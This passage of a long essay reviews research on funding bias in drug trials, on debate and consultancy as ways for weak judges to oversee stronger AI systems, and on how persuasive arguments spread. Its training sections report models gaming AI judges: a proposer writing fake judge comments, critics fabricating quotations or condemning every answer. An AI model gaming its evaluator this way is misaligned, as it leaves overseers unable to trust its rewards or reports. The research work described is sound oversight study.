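Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, separated these explanations by looking at trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different funders had tested the same pair of drugs. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

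In Oostrom's study of 509 published trials, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when the same drug was tested against the same competitor without that sponsorship. Because the comparison holds the drug and its competitor constant, the difference can't be explained by companies testing better drugs or choosing weaker competitors, though they tended to do both. Dosage, trial length, number of patients and the patients' age, sex and initial severity explained almost none of it. Most of the difference disappeared when Oostrom added unpublished trials, because companies had mainly published the trials that favoured their own drugs.

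So a doctor could check every page of a sponsored trial, find no flaw because there was none, and still overrate the drug. The funder's name was informative because it indicated what might be missing. Oostrom concludes that readers should discount sponsored results substantially, and roughly estimates that a proper discount would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by 10 percent and prescriptions by 8 to 18 percent. That estimate assumes that regulators and doctors don't already make the correction, but some evidence suggests that doctors make at least part of it.

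More recent trials show a similar pattern, though without Oostrom's controls. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded by industry alone and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. Some of these results may have been favourable because the drugs were good.

Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that researchers should give up the notion of funding bias because it stigmatises private research for its origin. He uses a case study to show that we can't assume industry-funded studies will differ from others. That is a good objection to applying the average discount to every trial, but Oostrom's results are hard to reconcile with abandoning discounts entirely.

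The discount can shrink when readers can see what is missing. In 2005 leading medical journals began to publish only trials that researchers had publicly registered in advance. Oostrom found that the sponsorship effect was smaller after that date, and smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones. Other practices changed in the same years, so registration may not be the only cause. The councillor could similarly require the consultant to list every inspection and load test before he carries it out.

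## Whether debate makes judges more accurate

The people who accepted wrong answers from trained models had nobody to point out the flaws. In a debate, an opponent has a reason to point them out, which should help the judge if lies are harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one person or AI system argues for a single answer and the judge can ask the consultant questions.

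### Stories the judge could not read

In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried debates of one or two turns on hard questions about long texts, and found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result with longer debates. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The only parts of the story the judge saw were short quotations that the debaters chose and the software marked as genuine. She could ask questions and end the debate when she liked, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

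Judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter. Just over half of the errors in consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, while 46 percent of the errors in debates happened because the honest debater missed an argument or quotation that would have helped. Michael and colleagues therefore expected debate to improve, and consultancy to get worse, as the people or systems arguing became more skilled. However, they found no difference between the two methods when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

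In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested stronger AI debaters on similar stories. They made a debater more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of a speech and keeping the one most likely to win over a judge. Judges gave more correct answers when the debaters were more persuasive, and human judges did better than AI ones. Both sides searched through drafts, and the side defending the true answer probably had better passages to choose from. When a lone persuader searches this way, its success usually becomes weaker evidence that it is right.

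### Hidden evidence and assigned lies

A later study, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), had less clear results. It used weaker AI models as judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, and compared debate with consultancy and with letting the judge answer alone. Debate generally led to more accurate judgments than consultancy. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. It could even lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters, or was the same model.

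Much of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from finding evidence. If the councillor could not open the bridge's inspection records, two rival engineers who quoted from them would help her even if her reasoning didn't improve. Once she has the records, the engineers can help only by improving her reasoning, which is harder.

Another reason consultancy did badly is how researchers set it up. They usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only 50 percent of the time. If the consultant could choose its own answer and was right on 90 percent of questions, that judge would be right 90 percent of the time. Michael and colleagues present their version as a worst case of training on human approval. Their result shows that judges do better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant is wrong half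 the time, but it provides little evidence about whether they would do better with debate than with an ordinary adviser.

### People who start with a mistaken belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger test in which nobody hid a text from the judge. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects. One pair was about whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Each of 507 people picked the statement they believed, took part in one of several procedures, and picked again. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people began with a mistaken general belief about their subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements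 in three turns of at most 100 words each.

Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3 percent before and 48.8 percent after, but made people more confident.

The rise in accuracy after a debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but the final accuracy is modest, since guessing between two statements would give 50 percent. The published percentages imply that this group had about 90 people. Another group of similar size read a debate, then answered a different question on the same subject, and finished at 58.4 percent, with a margin of error from 49 to 67 percent. The debate group began with more mistakes than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

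People had some sense of when a debate had helped them. In the conditions where they judged the debated statement, 61 percent of their judgements after the debate were right. Among judgements held with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were right, but only 28 percent of judgements were that confident. A councillor could therefore make a decision if a debate leaves her sure and ask for more evidence if it doesn't.

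### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI models that were weaker than the debaters to judge. The table compares some of these models with the human judges.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
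| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically clear. Most of the models probably knew the facts already, so they had little to learn from the true side but could still be confused by the false one. To give them more to learn, Carro and colleagues instructed half of the judges to start from a false general belief and half from a true one, which lowered accuracy to about 50 percent. Debate then raised it by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but hardly changed it for the other three large models. Instructing a judge to hold a belief imitates real belief imperfectly, because a judge that sticks to its first answer may only be following the instruction.

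*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a more specific account of when debate helps an AI judge. The study used programming problems and visual logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. One model proposed an answer, and a critic model could agree or disagree. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the proposer also defended its answer without a critic. Debate therefore gained no advantage from hidden evidence or from being compared with a consultant that had to lie.

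Judges without a critic tended to agree with the proposer. In three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised judges' scores by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives right and wrong answers equal weight. Judges in those pairs accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected right ones about as often as before. Accepting wrong answers matters in training because it rewards the model for mistakes.

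In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it had little to add. The judges also checked less for themselves once they had a critique, and tended to summarise its objection without testing it. A good critic of a program can name an input on which the program fails, but unless the judge works through that input, the judge has only the critic's assertion to weigh against the proposer's.

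Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs, so they could not fully separate these conditions from general ability. A follow-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added mathematics and found that debate helps only judges above a certain level of capability. A judge too weak to use an objection gains little from hearing even a good one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also found that an AI judge's success in debates rose with its general ability.

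### Several judges

If one judge has a blind spot, others might not share it. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining people's separate judgements into group votes. When more confident people's votes counted for more, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it, the best result of any procedure. Talking the debate over for several minutes did not make groups more accurate, as they were right 63.0 percent of the time before talking and 62.2 percent afterwards.

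Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. The researchers formed panels of three or seven judges and instructed them so that those with a false belief either outnumbered the others by one or were outnumbered by one. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent. Judges in the minority gave up their answer in 54 percent of cases, and those in the majority in 5 percent. Even when no consensus was required, outnumbered judges gave up their answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

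Seven-member panels that mixed different models did better, improving from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during discussion. Those judges also had different invented personalities, so the benefit may not have come from the mix of models. Enlarging a panel from three judges to seven made no clear difference. That would be expected if copies of a model share its weaknesses, since a persuader who can fool one copy can probably fool the rest. A council would do better to choose panel members with different training, rather than more people from the same profession, and to record their votes before they talk.

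### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

Debate can fail even when the judge can follow the arguments, if one side's style sways her. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. Two AI debaters had the same evidence, but one accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four techniques: returning to a point made early on, adding length, using professional jargon, or including logical fallacies. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

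Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. On average, the techniques moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Two features of the design probably made the techniques look stronger than they would be in an ordinary debate. Liu and colleagues first showed the debates to six AI models. They kept an altered version only if it moved at least one model's verdict towards the altered side and none the other way, and otherwise they generated a new one. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the fallacy or translate the jargon. But an AI system trained against human judges for a long time might find better techniques than these four.

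Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order. But the order was fixed within each story, so the two stories in which the true side went first may have been easier. The two rates average 52 percent, which suggests that these debates did little to improve accuracy overall. The study had no consultancy condition, so it can't show whether judges would have done better with a single adviser.

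The 88 judges who correctly said afterwards which side had used a technique chose that side 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the other judges. Judges who explained their verdict in terms of physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who gave other reasons. More careful readers may have been better at both noticing the technique and judging the case, so neither difference proves that a warning or a checklist would help. Still, a checklist reminding judges to return to the physical evidence would be easy to try.

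### Training a model by debate

In all of these studies the debaters had already finished their training. The original proposal was to train AI systems by rewarding them for winning debates, which gives them many more chances to discover what fools the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an early attempt at this, using questions about long texts. AI judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade. In earlier, preliminary experiments at NYU's Alignment Research Group, judges were also more accurate when debaters were more skilled, but the results were less clear because the same pattern appeared in comparison conditions without debate's distinctive features.

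Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a fuller test at Google DeepMind. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of the human raters.) One Gemini model learned to play two roles. As Alice, it wrote a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem. As Bob, it wrote a short criticism of the solution. A weaker Gemini model, which the researchers never updated, then gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If r is the share of verdicts in her favour, the rewards were

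Alice: r

Bob: 1 − r

In the debate training, the researchers used the true answers only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one version of Alice with the judge alone and another with the true answers as reward. At its best, the version trained with the judge alone solved 72.6 percent of new problems, compared with 74.7 percent for the one trained with Bob and 77.3 percent for the one trained on true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between the weak judge and a perfect one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain, because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

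The larger difference appeared later in training. Without Bob, Alice began judge hacking, or winning approval through the judge's errors, so her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. She inserted comments in the voice of the judge or of Bob into nearly all her solutions, and sometimes declared a problem faulty. With Bob, her accuracy stayed close to its peak. Developers working on questions without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, so a method that keeps accuracy steady is more useful to them than the two-point difference suggests.

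Bob also exploited the judge's biases unless the researchers restrained him. In early runs, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favored length. Limits of between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but they also kept Bob from fully explaining subtle errors, even when a longer explanation might have helped the judge.

Rewards affected behavior much more than instructions did. The researchers told Bob to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely conceded anything. In another experiment they told Alice to give wrong answers, but she learned to ignore that instruction and solve the problems, because the judge was easier to convince with correct solutions.

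Another experiment bears directly on whether the truth is easier to defend. Kenton and colleagues rewarded Bob for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whichever side that favoured, but he was slow to learn how to persuade the judge. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones fairly well when they rewarded him for that alone. Knowing the right answer was therefore not enough to make him convincing, at least to a judge who may have been stubborn or erratic.

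### Critics that learn to object to everything

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model on easier mathematics problems and saw more of this hacking (*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*). Their critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. In a version with four turns, it often called a solution correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

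The proposer's answers still improved, and with the weaker of two judges they improved more than under consultancy. A judge can reject most correct solutions and still reward accuracy. If it accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, the proposer triples its chance of a reward by being right. That may be good enough for a developer who will use only the proposer's answers, but it would be no use to a councillor who needs the judge's verdict. Wells and colleagues show results from a single training run for each set-up, and say that they put more effort into tuning the instructions for debate than those for consultancy.

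They blame the hacking on a critic that speaks last and gains only when the judge rejects a solution. Kenton and colleagues' main set-up had both features and held up much better, so those features can't be the whole explanation. Its word limits probably helped. It also had a different judge and harder problems on which the proposer still had much to learn. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by cutting its reasoning short, the critic began to invent quotations from the proposer's solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the proposer reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

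The amount of optimization also affects which way a judge errs. In Elasky and colleagues' study, critics that had not trained against the judge corrected its tendency to accept wrong answers. The critics in Wells and colleagues' study had trained against their judge, and they led it to reject right answers. A council that hires the same two consultants for every dispute should watch for a similar change as the consultants learn which objections sway its members.

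Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) varies the amount of optimization directly. For each problem, the group collected 50 solutions from a model and 50 criticisms of each solution, and had a weaker judge score every combination. It could then calculate what would happen if the proposer chose the best of 2, 10 or 20 solutions and the critic chose the most damaging of several criticisms. These choices correspond to a persuader's search through drafts, with a known number of drafts on each side.

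On a set of programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best made the proposer win more often but solve fewer problems. Adding one ordinary criticism of each solution reversed the fall in accuracy. On visual puzzles, selecting the judge's preferred solutions raised accuracy by about 20 points even without criticism. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) likewise found that models can learn to exploit AI judges that have no reference answers, and that just selecting the answer the judge rates best from several reproduces the pattern.

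Choosing the most damaging criticism made almost no difference to accuracy in Arcadia Alignment's experiments. This seems to conflict with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary finding that a critic that never learned was no better than no critic. Both findings may be right, because choosing among 20 solutions gives a proposer far fewer chances to find a way to beat a fixed critic than the thousands it gets in a long training run. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that a better critic might help only under heavier optimization. Its main results come from only 28 problems, so the experiments could have missed a small effect.

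### Harder questions, and advisers who may concede

Researchers need questions with known answers to score a judge, so nearly all these experiments used stories, facts, programs or mathematics. Kenton and colleagues warn that plausible but false arguments may be much harder for an AI judge to detect when no objective answer exists. A critic can identify a wrong line in a calculation within 100 words, but could need pages to show why a thirty-year forecast overestimates how likely each step is. A judge who allows pages also gives a dishonest critic more room to mislead.

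On some questions, judges may be more accurate when neither side has to win. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, gave pairs of AI models expert-level questions on which they disagreed. In the debate condition, each model had to defend its first answer throughout. In the collaborative condition, the models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed, and either could adopt the other's answer. Weaker AI judges were right 62.1 percent of the time after collaboration and 49.2 percent after debate.

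Part of the gain probably came from the models. When they agreed on an answer, the judge could usually accept it, so the result depended less on the judge's skill than on whether the better-informed model prevailed. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would undermine either procedure. Two engineers who want to know whether the bridge is safe could use their method to find the one measurement that would settle the matter, but a consultant whose fee depends on a new bridge has no reason to concede when the measurement shows that the existing one is safe.

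## Whether ideas that spread are selected for persuasiveness

In the debate experiments, researchers assigned someone to each side of every question and made sure the judge heard both. Nobody does this for a public controversy. People decide for themselves whether to defend, attack or ignore a claim, and listeners leave when they lose interest. The arguments that survive decades of this may persuade people more than they should, even if everyone who made them was sincere. A tradition of thought would then be an optimized persuader like the consultant, although its members would have no fee to disclose.

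### How an argument changes as people retell it

The biologist Richard Dawkins compared ideas to genes. On this account, people copy ideas with occasional errors, and the versions copied most become common. The anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that people copy ideas at all. In *An Epidemiology of Representations* (2005), he gives the example of someone who watches a cook make a soufflé. She tries to make a good soufflé of her own rather than reproduce each of the cook's gestures, mistakes included. In the same way, a listener treats a speaker's words as evidence of what he meant and forms a thought that is useful to her.

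Ideas change a little almost every time someone passes them on. They stay recognisable because the changes tend towards certain forms, which Sperber calls *cultural attractors*. Near an attractor the changes are small and cancel out, so people seem to be copying faithfully. Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, concludes that standard models of selection don't properly apply to culture, because those models assume reliable copying.

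If he is right, an argument can become more persuasive without anyone rejecting the weaker versions. Suppose everyone who retells an engineer's cautious report remembers the cracks and forgets the qualifications. After ten retellings the report will be alarming, although each person believed what they said. The theory doesn't imply that attractors are false. Mathematicians tend to repair a garbled proof, for example, because they have to work through the steps to retell it.

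*Conceptual tools for a natural science of society and culture* (Sperber, 2001) describes a tradition that could convince people regardless of the facts. The Dorzé of southern Ethiopia, whom Sperber studied around 1970, usually blamed misfortune on a broken taboo. Adults could list hundreds of taboos, so almost everyone had broken several. When a woman's eyes hurt, a diviner told her that the cause was honey, and she remembered eating some that her husband kept for offerings. Her memory was weak evidence for the diagnosis, because a diviner who names a common fault will often hear that the client committed it, whatever caused the misfortune. The diviners need not have been cheating. Sperber thinks their verdicts helped by easing tension between the woman's husband and his mother after his father died.

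### Reasoning as a tool for persuading

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), propose that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade other people and to assess their arguments. Someone who wants to persuade looks for support and ignores counterarguments unless he expects to have to answer them. This confirmation bias, which psychologists usually treat as a defect, is what one would expect if reasoning evolved for persuasion. People are much better at criticising claims that aren't their own. In one study, nearly all the mock jurors could find arguments against a verdict they had not chosen.

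On this theory, a sincere believer is already a mild advocate, so it matters whether other people correct him. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must say which ones to turn over to test a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." About 10 percent of people get it right alone, compared with about 80 percent in groups. Mercier and Sperber point out that most participants changed their minds only after someone thoroughly convinced them they were wrong, so they weren't just following a clever group member.

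Anyone can verify the answer to the card problem once they have heard the explanation, but most disputed questions have no such answer. The improvement also depends on disagreement. When everyone in a group already agrees, each member contributes reasons that nobody tests, and their shared opinion hardens. A tradition whose sceptics have left is in this position. Individuals can still test their own arguments in private, as Evans (2011) suggests in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*. Even if reasoning evolved for argument, he writes, people came to use it for reflection and making decisions.

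### Markets for rationalizations

Selection can be stronger when people want to believe something. Williams (2022), in *The marketplace of rationalizations*, observes that people cannot adopt a belief just because it would be comforting or would please their friends; they need reasons that seem to support it. When many people want the same belief, others can earn money, attention or status by supplying those reasons, and the best suppliers attract the largest audiences. Competition favours people who think like lawyers or press secretaries, but they may be sincere and need not know why they succeed.

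Much of the evidence comes from American political media. One study that Williams cites found that a newspaper's slant followed its readers' politics, and that two papers with the same owner were no more alike than two papers chosen at random. Another found that papers with mainly Democratic readers gave more coverage to Republican scandals, while papers with mainly Republican readers gave more to Democratic ones. The stories could all be true and still be filtered evidence, selected to meet readers' demand without an owner having to order it.

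Readers may also choose a newspaper that shares their views because they honestly consider it more reliable. Other findings are harder to explain that way. Partisans will pay to avoid hearing the other side's arguments, and those who accept a fact-checker's correction of a story that favoured their party don't support the party any less. Williams calls his theory speculative and says it needs more empirical work.

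The theory may apply even to frightening claims, though few people want to believe in a disaster. A belief can also show loyalty to a group, and a belief that outsiders find absurd may show it especially well.

### The reply that listeners are vigilant

If speakers could easily fool listeners, people would do better to stop listening. Mercier and Sperber argue that communication lasts only because both sides benefit from it, so listeners must have some protection. *Epistemic Vigilance*, by Sperber, Clément and colleagues, attributes this protection to a set of mental mechanisms. The most important compare a message with what the listener already believes and judge whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning. Even three-year-olds show signs of trusting competent speakers more.

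When people evaluate arguments carefully before accepting them, selection tends to favour true ideas. In a 1979 experiment that Mercier and Sperber describe, students heard either strong or weak arguments for a new compulsory exam. Students who would have to take the exam were much more persuaded by the strong arguments than by the weak ones. A tradition should therefore lose some of its bad arguments if it can spread only by convincing people who have something at stake.

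There is disagreement about how often vigilance protects people from deception. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday*, Mercier's book on the subject, agrees that people are less gullible than their reputation but is much less convinced that vigilance makes successful deception rare. The experiments on political conversations with AI models support the reviewer, since false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones when the listener had no way to check them. Comparing a message with existing beliefs can also make people easier to mislead inside a tradition, because someone who has accepted its first few claims will find the next one more plausible when it fits them.

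Mercier also questions whether people who repeat a strange idea really believe it. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that an employee who has seen the boss shredding documents will probably keep quiet out of fear. People who announce that the CIA organised the attacks of 11 September 2001 don't seem to fear that the agency will kill them, even though they supposedly think it is all-powerful. If they hold the belief too lightly to act on it, they may not have checked it as carefully as they would a claim about their own safety. In that case, the number of people who repeat an idea is poor evidence that any of them checked it carefully.

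### Who stays to hear the whole case

The economist Philip Trammell described how selection can act on the audience rather than on the arguments. People sometimes encounter an unusual claim, such as that Sikhism is true or that AI safety research is the best use of charitable money, and listen to a first round of arguments for it. Those who find the arguments weak turn to something else, while the rest raise objections and hear a second round. In Trammell's model, each person perceives an argument's strength as its real strength plus a random error.

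Suppose the case has five steps, each step convinces 80 percent of those who hear it, and people's reactions to the steps are independent. If 1,000 people start, the numbers are:

| Step | Hear it | Accept it | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 640 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 512 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 410 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 328 | 82 |

Suppose 1,000 people start listening to a five-step argument, and at each step 80 percent of the listeners are persuaded and continue while the rest leave. Only 33 percent accept the whole case (0.8 to the fifth power), but among the 410 people who hear all of it, believers outnumber sceptics four to one. The 672 sceptics leave at five different steps, and each one's objection is rejected by 80 percent of the people who heard the same step. Believers can truthfully say that most people who engage with the arguments agree with them, and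 that most people who know the answer to each objection think the objection is mistaken.

The calculation doesn't depend on whether the conclusion is true. Suppose the conclusion is false because the third step is wrong, and only 60 percent of the people who hear that step accept it. Then 307 people reach the last step and 246 of them accept it, which is again 80 percent. The 256 people who rejected the third step were right, but they have left, and most of the people who heard that step disagree with them. The flaw has lowered overall acceptance from 33 to 25 percent, but someone who talks only to the people who stayed can't detect the drop.

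Lasting differences between people strengthen the effect. If half of the audience accepts each step 95 percent of the time and the other half 65 percent of the time, 80 percent of the audience accepts the first step. Most of the people who reach the fifth step are from the more receptive half, so 90 percent of those who reach it accept it. They may be more gullible, or they may understand the subject better. In a field where a few people are far more able than everyone else, an outsider will struggle to tell whether a small group has seen something new or formed only because everyone else left.

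A weak first step can protect an argument's later steps from criticism. If the first step convinced 20 percent of 1,000 people instead of 80 percent, only 200 would examine the later steps, and fewer people would publish objections. People who discussed Trammell's model compared this to advance-fee fraud, in which an implausible story drives away everyone except those likely to pay. A rude leader can have the same effect by putting critics off reading further. Movements with this feature will face fewer informed critics and may last longer, even if nobody intended the effect.

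### Sempere's case against high estimates of AI risk

In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere used Trammell's idea to explain his unease about very high estimates of the risk from advanced AI, such as an 80 percent chance of doom by 2070. He wrote that a small, intelligent community had spent years producing convincing arguments for worry, and that no community had put as much effort into arguments against it. His own estimate was about 10 percent.

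Members of his forecasting group, Samotsvety, compared the situation to religious apologetics. Far more people work full-time on defending Christianity than on refuting it, so its defenders can answer most objections, and their opponents often don't know the answers. Even a fair-minded person who grew up among the defenders would feel that the defenders had the better arguments. Similarly, someone who hears the case for AI risk and puts the chance at one in a million is unlikely to spend a career saying so. Such people's objections might become much stronger if they had to work on them for years. The forecasters acknowledged that defenders of evolution have also prepared answers to every creationist objection, so such an imbalance doesn't show that a view is wrong.

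Sempere had also heard people who worry about AI say that each newcomer rejects their view for a different reason, and that they have to answer newcomers one at a time. Trammell's model predicts this, since people drop out at different steps. Sempere was also troubled that people often became more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many of the worried live. Separating people from their usual surroundings makes them more likely to adopt a group's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true.

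He saw that his reasoning could make him impossible to persuade, and listed things that could still change his mind, including mathematical proof, empirical evidence, successful predictions, his own experiments with AI models and the opinions of people he trusted for other reasons. He also expected his essay to suffer from the imbalance it described, because he had spent a few days on it and critics could easily spend several weeks on replies.

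### Replies to Sempere

The longest replies came from a commenter who had worked in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for very high estimates of the risk from AI. The commenter said that critics had argued back for years, perhaps with more total effort than the people who were worried, but had mostly produced the sort of argument that wins a conversation at work. By 2023 the subject had been debated long enough that a reader could easily find the main arguments on both sides. Unequal effort matters much less when people are looking for the thousandth argument than when they are looking for the tenth.

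That reply is good if the important objections are easy to find, but weaker if some of them take years of specialist work to find, because casual critics would have missed those however many there were.

The commenter also objected that the volume of argument is not evidence of anything by itself. If people are right to be very worried, they will write more about danger than about safety. If a reader distrusts them for writing mostly about danger, but would also take a balanced account as a sign that they weren't very worried, they cannot persuade him. To justify discounting their arguments, he needs a model of the arguers or of the process that produced the arguments.

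The commenter then offered such a model, in which MIRI set out to build advanced AI as fast as possible and became worried only after examining its assumption that all would go well. It lost an early donor, Peter Thiel, who came to find it too gloomy. Machine-learning researchers are far more numerous and have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe. The commenter was describing their own employer, so these claims deserve some caution, but they count against the idea that MIRI argued for danger because it benefited from doing so.

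They are weaker against Trammell's model, which requires no bad motives. Sempere replied that he was not alleging a conspiracy, since nobody needs one to explain why there are so many medieval proofs of God. The commenter was right that a count of arguments isn't enough, but the drop-out process is a model of how the imbalance arose. Sempere had no measurement of how many able people had left, or at which steps.

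Another commenter found the arguments for AI risk persuasive and arrived at a fairly high probability, then lowered it to about 5 percent because of worries like Sempere's. The commenter suspected that this habit rewards exaggeration, since people who expect others to lower their estimates can raise them to compensate. Advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate for the same reason. Someone else replied that the incentive could exist but that they saw no sign of people acting on it.

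### Whether the imbalance has lasted

Sempere's claim that nobody had developed the opposing case is harder to defend now. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long essay arguing that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. Sigal Samuel, the journalist who found both camps compelling, could read a developed worldview from each. In 2023, a reader might have found only a collection of objections from the opposing camp.

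One developed case doesn't show that the two sides now put in equal effort. But a reader who wants to allow for the imbalance can look for the steps on which the two accounts disagree, which is better than applying a guessed discount. She shouldn't be impressed that supporters of either account know it well and can answer its critics. Like the other account, the normal-technology view loses readers who find its early steps implausible, so in time it should gain a group of confident supporters whether or not it is correct.

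### Telling truth from appeal

If a tradition keeps arguments because they are true, its members should be good at predicting events. Williams suggests using forecasts to measure how closely commentators' analyses match reality, and reports that political pundits often do no better than chance. Good forecasters tend to be self-critical and willing to change their minds, but a market for rationalizations doesn't reward those qualities.

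A successful prediction supports only the steps of an argument that it depends on. Sempere divided the case for AI risk into the claims that AI will keep advancing, that this will cause social problems, that the problems will lead to a great catastrophe, and that the catastrophe will end in extinction. AI-written proofs such as that of the Riemann Hypothesis are strong evidence for rapid progress and against the prediction that AI would stall. They are much weaker evidence about whether people will keep control of AI, because someone who expects powerful AI to remain controllable could have predicted them too.

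Records of where people stop listening would also help. In the example with a false third step, 40 percent of listeners leave at that step and 20 percent at each of the others, so a full record would point to the flaw. But many people can also leave at a true claim because it sounds strange. The commenter from MIRI found the idea of AI killing everyone very weird and needed a long time to take it seriously. It therefore matters who leaves. If neuroscientists tend to drop out at a claim about brains, or machine-learning engineers at a claim about how fast AI will improve, that is more worrying than the same number of people dropping out at random.

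The most direct test of Trammell's model would be to present the whole case to people chosen at random. Trammell expected that most would not be persuaded. In Trammell's example, 33 percent of them would accept every step, whereas 80 percent of those who chose to stay until the last step would accept that step. Such a test would remove the selection of listeners but not the selection of arguments. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues randomly assigned people to hear an AI model argue for or against a conspiracy theory, both kinds of argument changed minds about equally. People in the test would therefore need to hear both sides, and someone would first have to pay able sceptics to spend a year or two developing the opposing case, which they would otherwise not bother to make.

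## Message testing and professional advocacy on AI risk

Arguments about AI risk can become more persuasive without anyone planning it, but some campaigners also deliberately select persuasive ones. In *message testing*, a group tries several versions of a message on samples of an audience and keeps the most persuasive one. Groups that warn about AI have done this since at least 2023, and consultants who want the public to accept AI do it too. A listener who learns that a message was tested this way has to decide what, if anything, to discount.

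### How campaigners tested their warnings

In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety set out to write a handbook on how to communicate the risk of extinction and call for a moratorium on more capable AI. Its founder, Nik Samoylov, invited supporters to contribute narratives to test in surveys. The group also tested billboards and ran a trial radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, when it had about $2,000 in its account. Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the news* describes similar work on media coverage, in which people rated their concern from 0 to 10 before and after seeing a news item.

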